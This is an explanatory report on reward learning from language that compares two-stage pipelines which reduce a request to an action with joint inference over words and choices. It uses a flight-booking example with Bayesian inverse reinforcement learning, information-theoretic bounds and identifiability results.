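# Learning rewards from language: two-stage pipelines through actions versus joint inference

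## What does it mean to learn a reward from language?

Reward learning from language is the study of how a machine can infer a person's general preferences from their specific requests. It draws on older research in instruction following, where a system turns a command into an action, and inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers the goals that would explain someone's behaviour. Most of the work has come from robotics and reinforcement learning, and the same problem now arises in assistants that run on large language models.

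*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The request selects one of the available flights. It also suggests a preference for JetBlue that may apply to future bookings, because the traveller could have called the same flight "the expensive one" but named the airline instead. An agent that books the right flight without learning this preference has done what the traveller asked, but the traveller will have to ask again next time.

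There are two main ways to learn a traveller's preferences from a request. A two-stage pipeline converts the request into an action, such as booking a particular flight, and then infers the preferences from the action alone. Joint inference treats the words and the flight they refer to as two pieces of evidence about the same preferences. Both need a precise definition of "preferences", which the field takes from reinforcement learning.

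### The basic terms

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The usual form is a weighted sum of features:

r(x) = θ·φ(x)

Here x is an outcome such as a flight, φ(x) is a list of numbers that describe it, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. Suppose φ has two entries: the first is 1 for a JetBlue flight and 0 otherwise, and the second is the price in hundreds of dollars. A traveller with θ = (3, −1) prefers JetBlue and lower prices. A $400 JetBlue flight scores 3 − 4 = −1 and a $300 Delta flight scores −3, so this traveller chooses JetBlue even though it costs $100 more. Only the comparison between scores matters, so multiplying both weights by ten changes the scores but not the choice. Lin and colleagues use eight such features.

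People rarely know their own weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane and much else. They could drive competently but doubted that they could write down the right weights, which is a good reason to learn them from evidence. The linear form can only represent preferences over the features in φ, though, so if the designer left out legroom, no setting of θ can represent a traveller who cares about it.

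The context is the situation in which someone makes a request, including the available options. For the booking agent, it is the list of flights on the screen. The same sentence can refer to a different flight in another context, or to none. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in every situation. The booking agent's policy is its way of choosing from any list of flights. A trajectory is the sequence of actions an agent takes. When there is only one choice to make, the trajectory is the option picked.

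Longer tasks need a Markov decision process (MDP). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by:

- a set of states and a set of actions,
- a distribution over starting states,
- transition probabilities, which fix how likely each next state is after each action,
- a reward function,
- a horizon (how many steps the task lasts), and
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

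An agent that books flights by clicking through an airline's website acts in a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the current page, an action is a click, the transition probabilities give the chance of each page loading next, and the agent receives a reward when it books the ticket. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Choosing from a list of three flights is a one-step problem, called a contextual bandit. The agent picks an option and receives its reward, and the choice doesn't affect the next list. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses this setting because it separates learning a reward function from planning a long sequence of actions. Lin and colleagues state the general problem as a series of MDPs that share one reward function, with one utterance in each, and then use the one-step case for flights. If θ stays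 the same while the lists change, a booking in March is evidence about a booking in June. That evidence is much weaker if the traveller flies for work in March and on holiday in June, because θ may have changed.

Instruction following maps an utterance and a context to a trajectory. Engineers have built such systems by supervised training on pairs of sentences and action sequences, by rewarding an agent whenever it completes the commanded task, or by parsing the sentence into something a machine can execute. Lin and colleagues observe that all of these systems interpret an utterance only in the context that produced it. Given "I'd like the JetBlue flight", such a system selects a particular flight from the current list. Sumers and colleagues describe an instruction as a partial policy because it specifies what to do in some situations but not others. Their simplest listener carries out the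 named action if it is available and otherwise picks an action at random.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, if a reward function scores every outcome zero, all behaviour is optimal. Most later methods also allow for human error by assuming that people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

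### Why new options are the test

Degeneracy does no harm as long as the options stay the same. Suppose a traveller chooses a $400 JetBlue flight over a $300 Delta flight and a $200 American flight. The weights (3, −1) explain the choice, but so do the weights (0, 1), which describe someone who doesn't care about the airline and prefers higher prices. Both rank JetBlue first, so an agent that learns the wrong weights still books the flight the traveller wants from this list.

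If the list instead has a JetBlue flight at $200 and a Delta flight at $500, the first set of weights gives JetBlue 1 and Delta −5. The second gives JetBlue 2 and Delta 5, so an agent using it spends an extra $300 on the wrong airline. Gleave and Toyer make the same distinction more generally. Some differences between reward functions, such as scale, never change the best policy and are safe to ignore, while others do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. Abbeel and Ng's method can work without resolving this ambiguity. It finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward function, even when it fails to recover that function. The guarantee covers the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations.

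Booking the requested flight doesn't show that a system has learned what the traveller wants. Lin and colleagues therefore score their models by held-out accuracy, the share of new option sets in which the inferred reward function picks the truly best option.

Even in the original context, a request may not settle which option the user prefers. If there are two JetBlue flights, both satisfy the sentence. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) defines a candidate action as correct if it meets the explicit requirements of a request, and as preferred if it also fits what the user wants but hasn't said. Its method stores those unspoken preferences as rules that a language model consults at each new request. It assumes that the preferences, much like the shared θ, stay stable while the system is in use.

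Language models also do not reliably apply earlier preferences to new questions by themselves. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested models on questions where they had to infer that a preference stated earlier in the conversation applied, without a reminder of it. The models often failed to make this inference. Reminders helped, but models in the GPT-5 series still did worse on inferred preferences with a reminder than on the original preferences without one.

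### Four designs

Published systems differ in what they retain once the person has finished speaking, and four designs are easy to confuse.

| Design | What it stores | What it can do when the options change |
|---|---|---|
| Language to policy | A mapping from an utterance and a context to an action | Act on a command in the new context, if the mapping carries over; without a command it has no basis for choosing |
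| Language to action to reward (two-stage) | An estimate of θ drawn from the options that the person's words picked out | Score any new option, with no separate record of which features the person named |
| Language straight to reward | A reward function computed from the words | Score any new option on the features or goals the person mentioned |
| Joint inference | A probability distribution over θ, drawn from the words and from the option they refer to | Score any new option, using the words for what the person mentioned and the choice for the rest |

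The big step is from storing a policy to storing a reward function. Abbeel and Ng defend it by noting that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. A driver who copied an expert's steering movements exactly would crash because the traffic is different every time, but the expert's trade-offs would still apply.

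*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about navigation, using a household robot that receives the command "go to the fruit bowl". The reward function can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while a policy has to produce a different route for each floor plan. Fu and colleagues also note an advantage of policies, which is that an agent with only a reward function must still learn or plan how to act in a new place, and this may take too long or be unsafe. That objection doesn't apply to flights, because scoring three options takes no planning.

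A system can map language directly to reward without learning from anyone's actions at use time. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for parsing commands into logical expressions that give positive reward for reaching a goal state. A planner then chooses the actions. Each of these reward functions applies only to the commanded task, whereas the θ in the flight example describes the traveller's preferences and applies across requests. Both are called rewards, but the difference matters when comparing results. A robot pursuing the same goal in a new house still receives a command, while the traveller's preferences have to guide a booking made without one.

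The other three designs in the table all produce a reward function, but they use different evidence to infer it. Lin and colleagues compare all three. Their action-only model uses the utterance to infer the reward only through the flight it refers to. Their reward-only model treats the utterance as a description of the reward and ignores the flights on offer. Their full model uses both kinds of evidence.

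### Two meanings of "two-stage"

The phrase "first map language to actions, then map actions to rewards" fits two kinds of system that work quite differently.

In the first kind, both stages run every time the person speaks. The traveller asks for the JetBlue flight, an instruction follower selects a flight, and IRL updates the estimate of θ from that selection without using the sentence itself. If the selected flight is the most expensive on the list, the update shifts the estimate towards a preference for expensive flights as well as for JetBlue.

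Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied only the second half of this arrangement. A person orders a robot to take an action, the robot treats the order as evidence about θ, and it then takes whichever action scores best on its estimate, even if that differs from the order. They considered a series of independent choices and a robot with a correct model of the person. They proved that acting on the average of the robot's updated beliefs about θ does at least as well in expectation as following every order, and that the two do equally well only if the person never gives a suboptimal order. This is a good argument for inferring rewards from orders, but it doesn't address what the wording adds, because an order in their model is already an action and has no wording.

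In the second kind, the two stages happen during training. Engineers collect commands paired with demonstrations of someone carrying them out, then use IRL to find reward functions that explain the demonstrations. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) trained a system this way in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* and transferred the result to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions. Fu and colleagues did this with a neural network that takes a command and a panoramic view of the room and outputs a reward. For each task, they trained it on a command and ten demonstrations sampled from the optimal policy. After training, the network computes the reward from the command without using an instruction follower, so at use time the system belongs with the designs that map language straight to reward.

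The two kinds lose information in different places. A pipeline that runs at use time discards the wording at every booking, including the part that distinguished a preference for JetBlue from a preference for expensive flights. A reward network trained on demonstrations keeps the wording as an input, but the demonstrations can teach it only what behaviour reveals. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in robots. Demonstrations show how to do a task but not which details of the scene matter for it, and with little data the learned reward comes to depend on irrelevant ones. How much information is lost depends on the commands. Fu and colleagues generated theirs from a fixed grammar ("go to X", "move X to Y"), and a path that ends at the cup contains most of the information in "go to the cup".

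Lin and colleagues' comparison, which uses a flight-booking game, tests the use-time question directly, because the action-only and full models share the same components and differ in whether the words count as evidence in their own right. They present the action-only model as representative of MacGlashan and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues. That model assumes that all information about the reward passes through the trajectory, which fairly describes how those systems get their training signal but fits less well with how Fu and colleagues' network behaves when someone gives it a command. Fu and colleagues compared learned rewards with learned policies, neither of which was a joint model. A good result in that comparison supports storing rewards rather than policies, but it doesn't show whether an agent loses useful information by discarding the traveller's words after finding the flight.

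## How does the two-stage pipeline work?

A two-stage booking agent needs a listener, which estimates which flight a sentence refers to, and a model of how people choose between options. The agent then uses the choice model to infer the reward weights θ that would have led someone to pick that flight.

### From the sentence to a flight

The listener computes p(ξ | u, M), the probability that the traveller means trajectory ξ given the utterance u and the context M. In this example, a trajectory is one flight on the list, and the context is the set of options.

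Lin and colleagues built their listener from two neural networks. BERT, a pretrained language model, converts the sentence into a list of numbers, and a smaller network does the same for each flight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives each flight a score for how well it matches the sentence. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The training data came from a game in which one person asked another to book flights. Training paired each sentence with the flight that was best under the speaker's weights. That flight can stand in for the one the speaker meant because speakers mostly asked for their best option.

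On held-out games, the listener ranked the best flight first 74% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three flights. A pipeline that passes on only the listener's top answer would therefore start its second stage from the wrong flight in about one round in four.

### From the flight to the weights

The second stage needs a rule for how a person with given weights chooses. The usual one is the noisily rational choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

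p(ξ | θ, M) = exp(β·r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ′))

Here r(ξ) is the reward of flight ξ under the weights θ, and the sum runs over every flight ξ′ on the list. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. For the traveller with weights (3, −1), a $400 JetBlue flight scores −1 and a $300 Delta flight scores −3. At β = 0 this traveller chooses at random. At β = 1 the chance of choosing JetBlue is 88%, and at β = 3 it is above 99%. As β approaches infinity, the traveller always takes the best flight, choosing at random with equal probability if several tie.

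*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the exponential by starting from a person who settles for options that, on average, fall short of the best one by some amount ε. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann model has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads the choices as widely as the shortfall allows and assumes nothing else about the person. A larger ε gives a smaller β. The derivation doesn't cover people whose mistakes are systematic, such as a traveller who tends to take whichever flight is at the top of the list.

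Bayes' rule then turns the choice model around:

p(θ | ξ, M) ∝ p(ξ | θ, M) · p(θ)

The prior p(θ) is the probability of each set of weights θ before the booking. The pipeline multiplies it by the probability that someone with those weights would have chosen ξ, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. When β is infinite and there are no ties, it reduces to a set of constraints, as Jeon and colleagues note. The chosen flight must score at least as high as every other flight on the list, and any θ that violates this gets zero probability.

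An observer can't infer β and the size of the weights separately from choices, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight. A careless traveller with strong preferences looks the same as a careful one with mild preferences. The designer therefore has to fix one or the other. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity and gave each speaker eight weights drawn from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. That allows 390,625 reward functions, so they approximated the posterior by sampling instead of scoring every one.

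### Two flights and nine hypotheses

In an example invented for this report, a traveller chooses between an expensive JetBlue flight (A) and a cheap flight on another airline (B). The traveller has one weight for JetBlue and one for low price. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so there are nine possible reward functions, all equally likely at the start. Flight A's reward is the JetBlue weight, and flight B's is the low-price weight. The traveller picks the flight with the higher reward, or picks either with equal probability if the rewards are tied.

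The traveller says "the JetBlue one", and the listener selects A with certainty.

| JetBlue weight | Low-price weight | Chance of choosing A | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

The third column adds up to 4.5, and dividing each entry by 4.5 gives the fourth. The JetBlue weight is 1 with probability 5/9 and −1 with probability 1/9, so its posterior mean is 4/9, or +0.44. The low-price weight has these two probabilities swapped, so its mean is −0.44.

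The choice of A shows only that the JetBlue weight is at least as large as the low-price weight. It doesn't show whether the traveller likes JetBlue or dislikes low fares, so the pipeline divides the credit equally. If the next list has two JetBlue flights at different prices, an agent acting on these means books the more expensive one.

### When the listener is unsure

A pipeline that keeps only the listener's top answer treats a narrow preference for one flight as a certainty. The alternative is to keep the whole distribution and let each flight count in proportion to its probability:

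p(θ | u, M) ∝ p(θ) · Σ p(ξ | u, M) · p(ξ | θ, M)

The sum is over the flights on the list. Suppose the traveller mumbles and the listener gives A a probability of only 60%. The weights that favour A then get a likelihood of 0.6 instead of 1, those that favour B get 0.4 instead of 0, and the ties stay at 0.5. The posterior means shrink from ±0.44 to ±0.09. At 80% they are ±0.27, and at 50% they are zero, so an utterance that the listener can't interpret doesn't change the estimate. The top-answer pipeline would give ±0.44 at both 60% and 80%. When the listener is both unsure and wrong, that pipeline moves the estimate a long way in the wrong direction.

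The action-only model that Lin and colleagues tested keeps the whole distribution, but first uses the listener to build a model of a speaker, who tends to choose sentences that would lead the listener to the intended flight. The probability of a sentence then depends on which other sentences the speaker could have used. Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of short utterances from the training games as these alternatives. They didn't expect modeling the speaker to help the action-only model much, because with three flights there is little doubt about which one a sentence refers to.

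Listener errors carry through to the reward. Lin and colleagues tested their full model while skipping the update in every round where the listener had picked the wrong flight. After six utterances, its lead over the reward-only model was 6 percentage points, 4 more than without skipping. A deployed agent couldn't do this, since finding the listener's errors requires the traveller's true weights. It could let the traveller click on the flight they want, though, and Lin and colleagues point out that a click would serve as a perfect listener for that list.

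### Updating over several bookings

After each booking, the posterior becomes the prior for the next one:

p(θ | first i bookings) ∝ p(ξᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) · p(θ | first i − 1 bookings)

Suppose the invented traveller's second list has two JetBlue flights, one cheap and one expensive, and the traveller asks for the cheaper one. Only the low-price weight affects this choice. A weight of −1 is impossible, and a weight of 0 would have produced the choice half the time. Three of the nine hypotheses survive: the weights (0, 0) have probability 0.2, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) have 0.4 each. The mean for low price moves from −0.44 to +0.40, so the second booking corrects the mistake from the first. The mean for JetBlue also rises, from 0.44 to 0.80, even though both flights were JetBlue, because a traveller who doesn't mind low fares probably had some other reason to choose A over B the first time.

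This correction depends on the lists. If JetBlue is always the expensive option, every booking repeats the first comparison. As the traveller keeps choosing A, ties become less plausible, the means move towards +0.67 for JetBlue and −0.67 for low price, and the agent becomes more confident that the traveller likes high fares.

Jeon and colleagues write the update as a single product, with one factor for each piece of evidence and a separate β for each kind. The product is valid if the pieces of evidence are independent once θ is fixed. That is a reasonable assumption for separate bookings but less safe for sentences, because someone who has already said "I prefer JetBlue" may not say it again.

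### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many systems look for the single reward function that best explains the behaviour instead of computing a posterior. Fu and colleagues trained their reward network with a method of this kind, maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that people produce a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), where r(τ) is the trajectory's total discounted reward. This is the noisily rational choice model with β = 1, applied to whole trajectories. Training adjusts θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

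Each adjustment compares how often the demonstrator took each action in each state with how often an agent following the current reward function would. Training raises the reward for state-action pairs that occur more often in the demonstrator's behavior than in the agent's, and lowers it for those that occur less often. Learning stops when the two frequencies match.

Suppose a traveller books a $400 JetBlue flight over a $300 Delta flight. If the features are an indicator for JetBlue and the price in hundreds of dollars, the JetBlue flight is (1, 4) and the Delta flight is (0, 3). With both weights at zero, the model assigns each flight equal probability, so the expected features are (0.5, 3.5). The observed features exceed these by (0.5, 0.5), so the first step raises the weights on JetBlue and on price by the same amount. With so little evidence, this method divides credit evenly between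 the two features, as Bayesian IRL does.

In longer tasks, working out what an agent would do under the current reward function takes a lot of computation, because it means solving the whole task again at every step of training. Fu and colleagues avoided this heavy computation by training in simulated houses divided into a grid, with known layouts, where they could compute the best behaviour exactly. Once trained, the network does not need a map.

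Noise in people's choices can help to identify their rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, offers a way to resolve IRL's degeneracy in problems with entropy regularization, where the agent also gains from varying its behaviour. In the one-step choice model, the log odds of choosing A over B equal β times the difference in their rewards, so a traveller who books A 88% of the time reveals how much better A is, whereas one who always books A reveals only that it is better. Measuring such a frequency takes many choices from the same list, but a booking agent usually sees each list once.

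### What the designs assume about language

IRL originally did not use language. In Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the input is either a complete policy or a set of observed trajectories. When many reward functions fit, they use linear programming to choose the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Such a method can use a person's words only after something else has converted them into behaviour.

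*Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) made an early connection between language and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Its data were commands paired with demonstrations in a grid of coloured rooms, where an agent can push toys around. The method first runs IRL on the demonstrations to get a reward function for each task. It then estimates how probable each word is under each reward function, alternating between guessing which reward function lay behind each pair and re-estimating the word probabilities. Given a new command, the agent multiplies the probabilities of the command's words under each reward function and pursues the reward function with the highest product.

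They trained a simplified version on six sentences covering two tasks, going to the green room and taking a star there. For "Go to green room", the correct reward function was nearly 500 times as probable as the other. For "Go with the star to green", the wrong one was about 25 times as probable, so the agent left the star behind. The word "go" had appeared mostly with the first task, and the model did not use sentence structure. With so little data, the experiment only demonstrates the mechanism. The fuller system, which would have parsed the sentences, was still unfinished.

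MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues next treated the problem as translation in *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014), which defined tasks as reward functions and learned the meanings of individual words from demonstrations. According to *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, the system that MacGlashan and colleagues built in 2015 translates language into logical statements about the world, which also serve as the reward function.

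In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues describe a closely related system that learns from a trainer's feedback instead of demonstrations. A designer supplies general tasks, such as "some object is in some room". The command "take the yellow chair to the red room" selects that task and adds the constraints that the object is yellow and the room is red. A statistical translation model, built in the early 1990s for translating between human languages, gives the probability of the English sentence for each possible combination of task and constraints. Bayes' rule converts these into probabilities over the tasks that are possible in the current house, and a planner carries out the most likely one. After each session, the system adds every candidate translation to its training data, not just the one it acted on, and weights each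 by its probability.

These systems treat a command as a complete description of a goal, which must be expressible in a reward language that engineers design by hand. Fu and colleagues criticize the 2015 system for depending on such a language. This approach suits "go to the green room", but for "I'd like the JetBlue flight" it would give a reward of 1 to any JetBlue flight and 0 to the rest, regardless of price. That avoids the mistaken preference for expensive flights, but it can't represent a trade-off between airline and fare.

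Jeon and colleagues propose, more generally, treating many kinds of human input as choices from a set of options, which the person may never see written out. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can compare stopping where it was with the path it was about to take. To interpret an input, the robot needs to know the options and their grounding, meaning which trajectories each option stands for. The researchers warn that a robot that assumes the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward.

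For language, the options are all the utterances the person could have used. Each utterance stands for every trajectory consistent with it, all equally likely, and its value is the average reward of those trajectories. People then choose utterances in the noisily rational way:

p(u | θ) ∝ exp(β · average reward of the trajectories consistent with u)

Suppose a list has JetBlue flights at $400 and $200, which score −1 and 1 for the traveller with weights (3, −1). "A JetBlue flight" scores the average of the two, 0, while "the cheaper JetBlue flight" scores 1. At β = 1 this traveller is about 2.7 times as likely to use the second phrase as the first, so using the vaguer phrase is a little evidence that price matters less to the speaker. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told not to go into the water. Standing still would satisfy the instruction, but a person who wanted that would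 have said so. They show that the formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account in linguistics of how listeners reason about what a speaker could have said instead.

Unlike a pipeline that runs IRL on one selected flight, this also uses what the person could have said as evidence. But an utterance's value still depends only on the trajectories it picks out. On the list with flights A and B, "the JetBlue one" and "the expensive one" both pick out A, so the formula gives them the same probability under every θ.

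## What is lost when an utterance is reduced to an action?

A two-stage booking agent learns about the traveller only from the flight its listener selected. Information theory gives an upper limit on how much the agent can learn this way and the conditions under which it loses no information.

Both results use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For the weights θ it is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ)

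where the sum runs over the possible reward functions. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and nine equally likely reward functions have an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(θ; u) = H(θ) − H(θ | u)

Here H(θ | u) is the uncertainty about θ that remains, on average, after hearing the utterance u. If people with different weights θ all talked alike, the mutual information between θ and u would be zero.

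### The data-processing argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The traveller's weights θ influence the utterance u.
2. The listener computes its selected flight, ξ̂, from the utterance and the list of options M. It has no other evidence about this traveller's weights.
3. IRL then infers θ from ξ̂ and M alone.

Someone who already knew the utterance and the list would learn nothing more about θ by seeing which flight the listener selected. That holds even if the listener picks at random among the likely flights. With the list fixed throughout, it follows that

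I(θ; ξ̂) ≤ I(θ; u)

This is the data-processing inequality. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a Duke University course on information theory, summarizes it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof expands the information that the utterance and the flight carry together in two ways:

I(θ; u, ξ̂) = I(θ; ξ̂) + I(θ; u | ξ̂) = I(θ; u) + I(θ; ξ̂ | u)

The last term is zero because the flight adds no information about θ once the utterance is known. Rearranging the rest shows that the loss is exactly I(θ; u | ξ̂), the information the utterance still provides about θ when the selected flight is already known. The IRL stage can't recover any of this information because its only inputs are the flight and the list.

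The inequality compares the flight with the utterance and the list together, so it gives no reason to prefer a reward-only model, which uses the utterance but loses the information in the list. It also covers only the information available, and a real system may fail to extract it. A model with wrong assumptions about how people talk could do worse with the utterance than with the flight alone.

### When nothing is lost

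The two sides of the inequality are equal when the selected flight is a sufficient statistic for θ, meaning that it keeps all the information about θ in the utterance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information* gives Fisher's factorization criterion as a test. The flight is sufficient if the probability of the utterance splits into two factors, one that depends only on θ and the flight, and another that depends on the utterance but not on θ.

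Suppose the traveller's weights affect the words solely through the flight the traveller means. Then

p(u | θ, M) = Σ p(u | ξ, M) · p(ξ | θ, M)

with the sum over the flights on the list. If every utterance fits only one flight, and the listener always finds it, a single term survives:

p(u | θ, M) = p(u | ξ̂, M) · p(ξ̂ | θ, M)

The first factor doesn't involve θ, and the second depends on the utterance only through the flight, so the criterion holds. The pipeline therefore loses no information about the reward if the words depend on the reward only through the intended action and the first stage always infers that action correctly.

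Little is lost when an unambiguous command, such as "go to the red door" in an example from Lin and colleagues, is reduced to an action. More is lost with flight requests, because people with different preferences can want the same flight and describe it differently.

### Two utterances, one posterior

In the two-flight example, A is an expensive JetBlue flight and B is a cheap flight on another airline. "The JetBlue one" and "the expensive one" both refer to A, so the pipeline infers the same mean weights from either utterance, +0.44 for JetBlue and −0.44 for low price.

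The next list has a cheap JetBlue flight (C) and an expensive flight on another airline (D). C has both features and D has neither, so C's reward is the sum of the two weights and D's is zero. The means of the two weights cancel, so the agent is indifferent after either utterance. The full posterior doesn't favour either flight, because C is better, D is better, or they tie, each with probability 1/3. A human assistant who had heard the request would probably offer C to the traveller who said "the JetBlue one" and would be less sure what to offer the other traveller.

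The loss in bits depends on how people choose their words. Suppose a traveller picks a flight and then names the feature with the larger absolute weight, breaking ties with a coin toss. This traveller always says "the JetBlue one" if the weights are 1 for JetBlue and 0 for low price, and always says "the expensive one" if they are 0 and −1. Travellers who want B say either "the cheap one" or "the one that isn't JetBlue".

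Under these rules, the utterance carries 1.11 bits about θ, while the choice between A and B carries 0.67. Reducing the utterance to a flight therefore discards 0.44 bits, or 40% of what the traveller conveyed. If the traveller had chosen between the two descriptions by coin toss, whatever the weights, the pipeline would have lost nothing, even with the same four sentences.

### How much a choice can carry

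Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, FlightPref, has far more reward functions. Each has eight weights with five possible values, so identifying one takes 8 · log₂ 5, or 18.6 bits. A choice among three flights provides at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and only if the agent considered all three equally likely beforehand. As the agent learns, it can predict more of the choices, so it gains less information from each one.

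Xie applies the same count to a puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin with a balance. Each weighing has three outcomes, so k weighings can distinguish at most 3ᵏ cases. By this count, identifying one of FlightPref's 390,625 reward functions would take at least 12 choices, but a game has only six rounds. Six choices allow 729 sequences, so on average more than 500 reward functions share each sequence.

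An agent doesn't need all 18.6 bits to book well. The scale of the weights doesn't affect choices, so the agent never has to distinguish a set of weights from the same weights doubled. In FlightPref this saves only about 0.02 bits, because just 6,560 of the reward functions can be doubled without leaving the permitted values. More of the saving comes from reward functions that differ slightly in one or two weights but still favor the same flight in most lists.

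An utterance can take many more forms than the three possible choices. One FlightPref player asked for any airline except JetBlue, said that price and number of stops counted against a flight, and preferred Delta if it was affordable. Taken at face value, this gives the signs of four weights. Knowing a weight's sign cuts its five possible values to two, which gives 1.32 bits, so the four signs give 5.3 bits, more than three times what the choice can carry. Even so, Lin and colleagues note that players who tried to describe their whole reward function left the trade-offs between features ambiguous. This player, for example, didn't say how much more a Delta flight could cost before an American one became the better choice.

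### What goes missing

Even if the listener finds the right flight every time, reducing the utterance to that choice loses information, most obviously which feature the traveller named. Lin and colleagues observed that speakers tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights, so a mention of JetBlue suggests that the JetBlue weight is large as well as positive. The chosen flight doesn't show which of its features was the reason for the choice.

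The reduction also loses how strong a preference is and what the speaker would trade for it. A traveller with weights of 3 for JetBlue and −1 per hundred dollars will pay up to $300 extra to fly JetBlue. If the traveller states this limit and then takes a $400 JetBlue flight over a $300 Delta flight, the choice shows only that JetBlue is worth at least $100 extra to them. One FlightPref player wrote "i would never fly with delta and american!", and the pipeline would treat this the same as a mild preference for the same flight.

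People also mention features that don't vary among the current options. The same player added that, without a choice of airline, they liked long stopovers because they could rest or go sightseeing. An agent needs this information for other lists, where the preferred airlines may be unavailable. But if the flights on the current list all have similar stopovers, the agent can't infer this preference from the selected flight.

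A related problem is that a choice can't separate features that happen to coincide. Hwang and colleagues describe a robot arm carrying a mug past a laptop and a person. A single demonstration might fit a preference for keeping away from the laptop, staying near the person, both, or simply moving in a curve. The instruction "Stay away from my laptop" would resolve the ambiguity. The demonstration can also clarify the instruction. If the person says only "Stay away", the path indicates what to avoid. In the flight example, the designer restricted the possible explanations to a short list of features, but a reward model that learns from raw positions and angles can pick up many more coincidences.

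An imperfect listener loses more information, because passing on only its most likely flight discards its uncertainty. Passing on its full distribution over flights keeps that uncertainty. The distribution is a sufficient statistic for θ if the words depend on θ only through the intended flight and the listener's probabilities are accurate. It doesn't recover what is lost when the words depend on θ directly, as in the choice between "JetBlue" and "expensive".

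The listener's errors do more harm than its uncertainty because the second stage treats them as evidence for the wrong weights. Suppose the traveller cares only about low fares and asks for B, but the listener selects A. If the second stage assumes that people always choose the best flight, it gives the traveller's true weights a probability of zero. Updating on later bookings only multiplies that zero, so no amount of correct evidence can raise it.

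The second stage can avoid this by allowing for a known error rate, but each selection then carries much less information. FlightPref's listener was right 74% of the time. If its errors fell evenly on the other two flights and were unrelated to the traveller's weights, its top answer could carry at most 0.50 bits per round, compared with 1.58 for a listener that made no errors.

### What IRL leaves ambiguous anyway

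Reward learning is ambiguous even without language. If the traveller had clicked on A without saying anything, 2.50 of the original 3.17 bits of uncertainty would remain. The words can remove only uncertainty that the choice leaves, so discarding them loses at most 2.50 bits. In the example above, the words would have removed 0.44 bits.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function would remain with unlimited data. They treat a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If two reward functions produce the same data, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them, so the reward function is only partially identifiable. Anything computed from the data inherits the same ambiguity. This is similar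 to the data-processing inequality, but it concerns what can be identified in principle, not the average number of bits.

The amount of ambiguity about the reward function depends on how people behave. If they always act optimally, even knowing their best actions in every state can't rule out changes to the reward function that keep the same actions optimal. If they follow the noisily rational model with a known β, much less is left undetermined, because the frequency of each choice reveals how strongly they prefer it. One change that still goes undetected is potential shaping. On an airline's website, this would mean adding a reward when the traveller reaches the payment page and subtracting it, adjusted for the discount factor, when they leave. This doesn't change how routes through the site compare with one another, so the traveller behaves the same way.

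Skalse and colleagues add that these results assume unlimited data from people who behave exactly as the algorithm models them, but human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

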